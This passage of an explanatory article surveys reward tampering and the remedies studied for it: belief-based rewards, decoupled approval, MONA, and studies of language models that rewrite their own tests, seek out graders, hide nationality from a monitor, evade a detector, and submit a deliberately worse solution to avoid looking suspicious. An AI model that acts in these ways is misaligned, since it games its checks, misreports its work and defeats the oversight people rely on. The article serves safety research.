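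Both designs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can inspect the function, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for later changes might also modify its function to learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction.

### Learning the intended reward directly

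An agent can treat the intended reward, Θ\*, as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, instead of obeying whatever function is in force. Nothing the agent does can change Θ\*. Its actions can still affect the user's evidence, but that evidence affects the reward only through the agent's later actions. By the path test, the agent's only motive for affecting the evidence is to make it more informative. The agent has the same motive if it is scored by the function that a fixed default policy would have led to, which is the repair for the child who asks its parents.

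In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. It can also prepare for several possible goals while it is still unsure, which may make it more careful about side effects.

However, the designers have to specify how the evidence relates to the truth, because the agent never observes Θ\* and so can't learn from experience how reliable the user is. Suppose the agent initially considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be the intended goal. If the designers specify that corrections are right 90% of the time, one correction makes the agent 90% confident in diamonds. If they specify 50%, a correction is no evidence, and the agent will ignore it however often the user repeats it.

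Everitt and colleagues point out that corrections the agent has tampered with don't fit designers' common assumption that users pursue their goals more or less rationally. They suggest an agent that learns the intended reward but plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that follows the current reward function, and the agent has no motive to stop them.

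### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of these designs keeps the camera lens clean. One theoretical solution is a reward function that depends on everything the agent has seen and done. In the camera grid, it could give a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which gets the diamond into the goal area. The agent can't earn this reward by tampering with the camera, but anyone able to write the function already knows which moves solve the task and could program them directly. This design also doesn't prevent function tampering, because the original function no longer determines the agent's reward once the agent has replaced it.

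In 2012, Bill Hibbard made a more practical suggestion, which was to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead needs a model to predict what it will see, and the model's internal state summarizes those beliefs. If the agent sticks a picture of a diamond on its lens, it can keep track of having put it there. It still believes that the square behind the picture is empty, so it gets no reward for the picture.

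The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the format of those beliefs can change. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a predictive model stores 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still used the old format would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for this may try to preserve its predictive model, but as before, it has no such motive if it plans as if the model will never change.

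The belief must also contain the facts that matter for the task. A model trained to predict observations will keep track of a hidden diamond only if the diamond could affect what the agent sees later. In the grid it can, because trying to add a fifth picture clears the whole lens. If nothing could clear the lens, the model would be much less likely to keep track of what was behind it.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can use belief-based rewards and also ignore later changes to its reward function, which addresses both kinds of tampering under their assumptions. They analyse what ideal agents would do and leave practical algorithms to future work. They do not rely on locking or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

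### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that works with ordinary neural networks. A supervisor scores how good each action is overall, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can be myopic (γ = 0) and maximise only the present score. Myopia removes the incentive to prepare for later tampering, but the agent still gains from an action that corrupts the score given to that same action.

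In their remedy, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for collecting apples and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to the next score. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| | Collecting apples | Pressing the button |
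|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval | 1 | 0 |
| Average score received for the action performed | 1 | 10 |
| Average score received for the action asked about | 6 | 5 |

With decoupling, the agent presses the button half the time, which raises its average score by 5 points. This increase is the same whichever action the agent asks about, so collecting apples still scores 1 point higher, and training makes it more likely.

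In general, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) the supervisor's approval, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update to a policy π is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The expectation splits this way only because k and the action performed are independent. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so any increase in some is offset by decreases in others. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had tampered with the scores.

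The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, which is the weakest point of the method. An agent would break this assumption by convincing its supervisor that pressing buttons is good, because that raises one score without changing the other. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside the assumption. But some assumption is unavoidable, because if tampering could replace every score with the same constant, no algorithm could learn anything from the scores.

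The method was tested in a 3D environment where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The environment stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

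| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action performed | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
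| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. The better of the decoupled agents therefore tampered no more often than we would expect by chance.

Even without decoupling, approval prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained this way collected apples normally until they came across a block, threw it to raise their score, and went back to the apples. They did not look for blocks, because a myopic agent gets no credit for reaching a place where it can tamper.

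The detector made things worse. When Uesato and colleagues tested it on a separate tampering agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

With decoupling, the agent's return was about 7% below the ideal (13.7 against 14.8), and the gap would probably be larger in practice. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the scores were already based on knowledge of how to do the task. A human supervisor who can't foresee the consequences of an action would give worse advice, and the agent would learn to follow it.

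### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to tampering that takes several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent's score for an action includes the rewards that follow it. A MONA agent's score for action aᵢ in state sᵢ has only two parts:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a prediction market, but must not see how the action turned out. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer.

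One of their experiments gives a language model a programming problem in two steps. It first writes tests, which earn a reward for being correct, and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing them. Nobody checks whether the tests are thorough. Here are some invented numbers:

| | Reward for correct tests | Share of tests the code later passes | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | Overseer's forecast | MONA score for the tests |
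|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trivial tests | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because it credits them with the easy reward that comes later. In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests, where the MONA agent did much better despite its lower training scores. This pattern held over ten runs of each method.

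In another setting, a language model reviewed simulated loan applications in which nationality affected repayment. A monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision, while MONA did not. The third setting was a gridworld where ordinary agents learned to block a camera to score twice. The MONA agents got no extra supervision for detecting the cheating in any of these settings.

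Forecasts could be fairly noisy and still work well. But when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step tampering could return even with a myopic agent. This could be hard to avoid in practice, because comparing forecasts with outcomes is the obvious way to improve them. A developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the best results also lets outcomes influence the final agent's behavior, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

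MONA also gives up some good strategies. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in the second game that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have scored it badly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. They advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. Path-specific objectives give up less in principle, because they ignore only the reward that comes through delicate parts of the world, but someone has to identify those parts first.

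MONA doesn't prevent tampering within a single step. An agent still gains by flattering its user or by making its overseer's forecast too optimistic. Cursor's broken tool calls would have benefited the model just as much under MONA, because the benefit came within the same training example.

### Language models that tamper with tests

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and co-authors, was an early study of this problem in language models. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks where they could cheat in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. A few times, the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do.

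Later models have needed no such preparation. Højmark and colleagues describe two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks. The reward depended only on whether the solution passed the tests, and both models learned to modify the test files. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is reward function tampering, because the tests are the reward function.

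Reports on commercial models mostly describe something milder, in which a model tries to find out what the grader checks or exploits its gaps. Højmark and colleagues bring several of them together:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.
- Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
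- Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts at tests designed to reveal such behaviour.

These figures show that models look for graders without being asked to. One of Anthropic's models obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The figures can't show a trend because they measure different things in different conditions.

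A small experiment shows what can happen when a model fully controls its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a 2-billion-parameter model to rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and the same questions, most of them about the model itself, but their outputs came to differ widely. One run produced declarations of love for the universe and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. In some answers, the model wrote that the answer deserved full marks. The training didn't directly reward the model for giving high ratings, only for giving valid ones. But the model read each answer before rating it, so self-praise in the answer could still raise the rating.

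### Whether training makes models side with the grader

A model that aims for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. Besides the test of broken promises, they used three coding style questions with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned from synthetic documents that the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the first will use single quotes and the second will use double.

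The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting wishes, because in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader.

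They then applied it to four checkpoints of the o3 run, using 14 sets of coding tasks. The preference for the grader over users, leadership and European law grew as training went on. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents said. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

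The effect on honesty also appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report. Beliefs about the grader made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint. Telling the late checkpoint that the grader rewards task completion left its rate of broken promises close to what it had been before it saw any documents. Only telling it that the grader rewards honesty reduced that rate sharply. The late checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

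In Redwood's two models, this tendency grew stronger after they learned to tamper. Before Redwood's training, gpt-oss-120b's choice between two ways of writing a list shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards whichever one it believed the grader preferred. After it had learned to alter tests, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

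The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this growth in the open model Olmo 3 by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but found none. This kind of training may not always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative finding on a new model could mean only that the documents didn't work.

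### Why the trait might spread

One explanation is that working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, whereas a particular trick is useful in only a few. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, divided equally among ten kinds of task. At most 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works in only one kind of task, but all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

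*Physics of RL*, a blog post, develops this idea in a simple mathematical model. In this model, the less likely an AI is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be for such reasoning to take over, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common.

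Developers often respond to a bad habit by adding tasks that don't reward it. This works against a narrow trick, but a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will do well on the added tasks too. If variety does favour reward-seeking, the added tasks could even strengthen it.

Developers may at least be able to anticipate such a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked internal features of a language model over 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, though the size of the change varied. This comparison did not require knowing what a feature meant, but developers would need to know that to recognise a feature that represents the grader.

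Penalising the tampering that a monitor catches can teach a model to tamper in ways the monitor misses, which is also the weakness of the detector in the apple experiment. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose letting the model learn from detected cheating, but confining what it learns to a separate set of parameters that the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could also remove cheating that the monitor had never detected, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.
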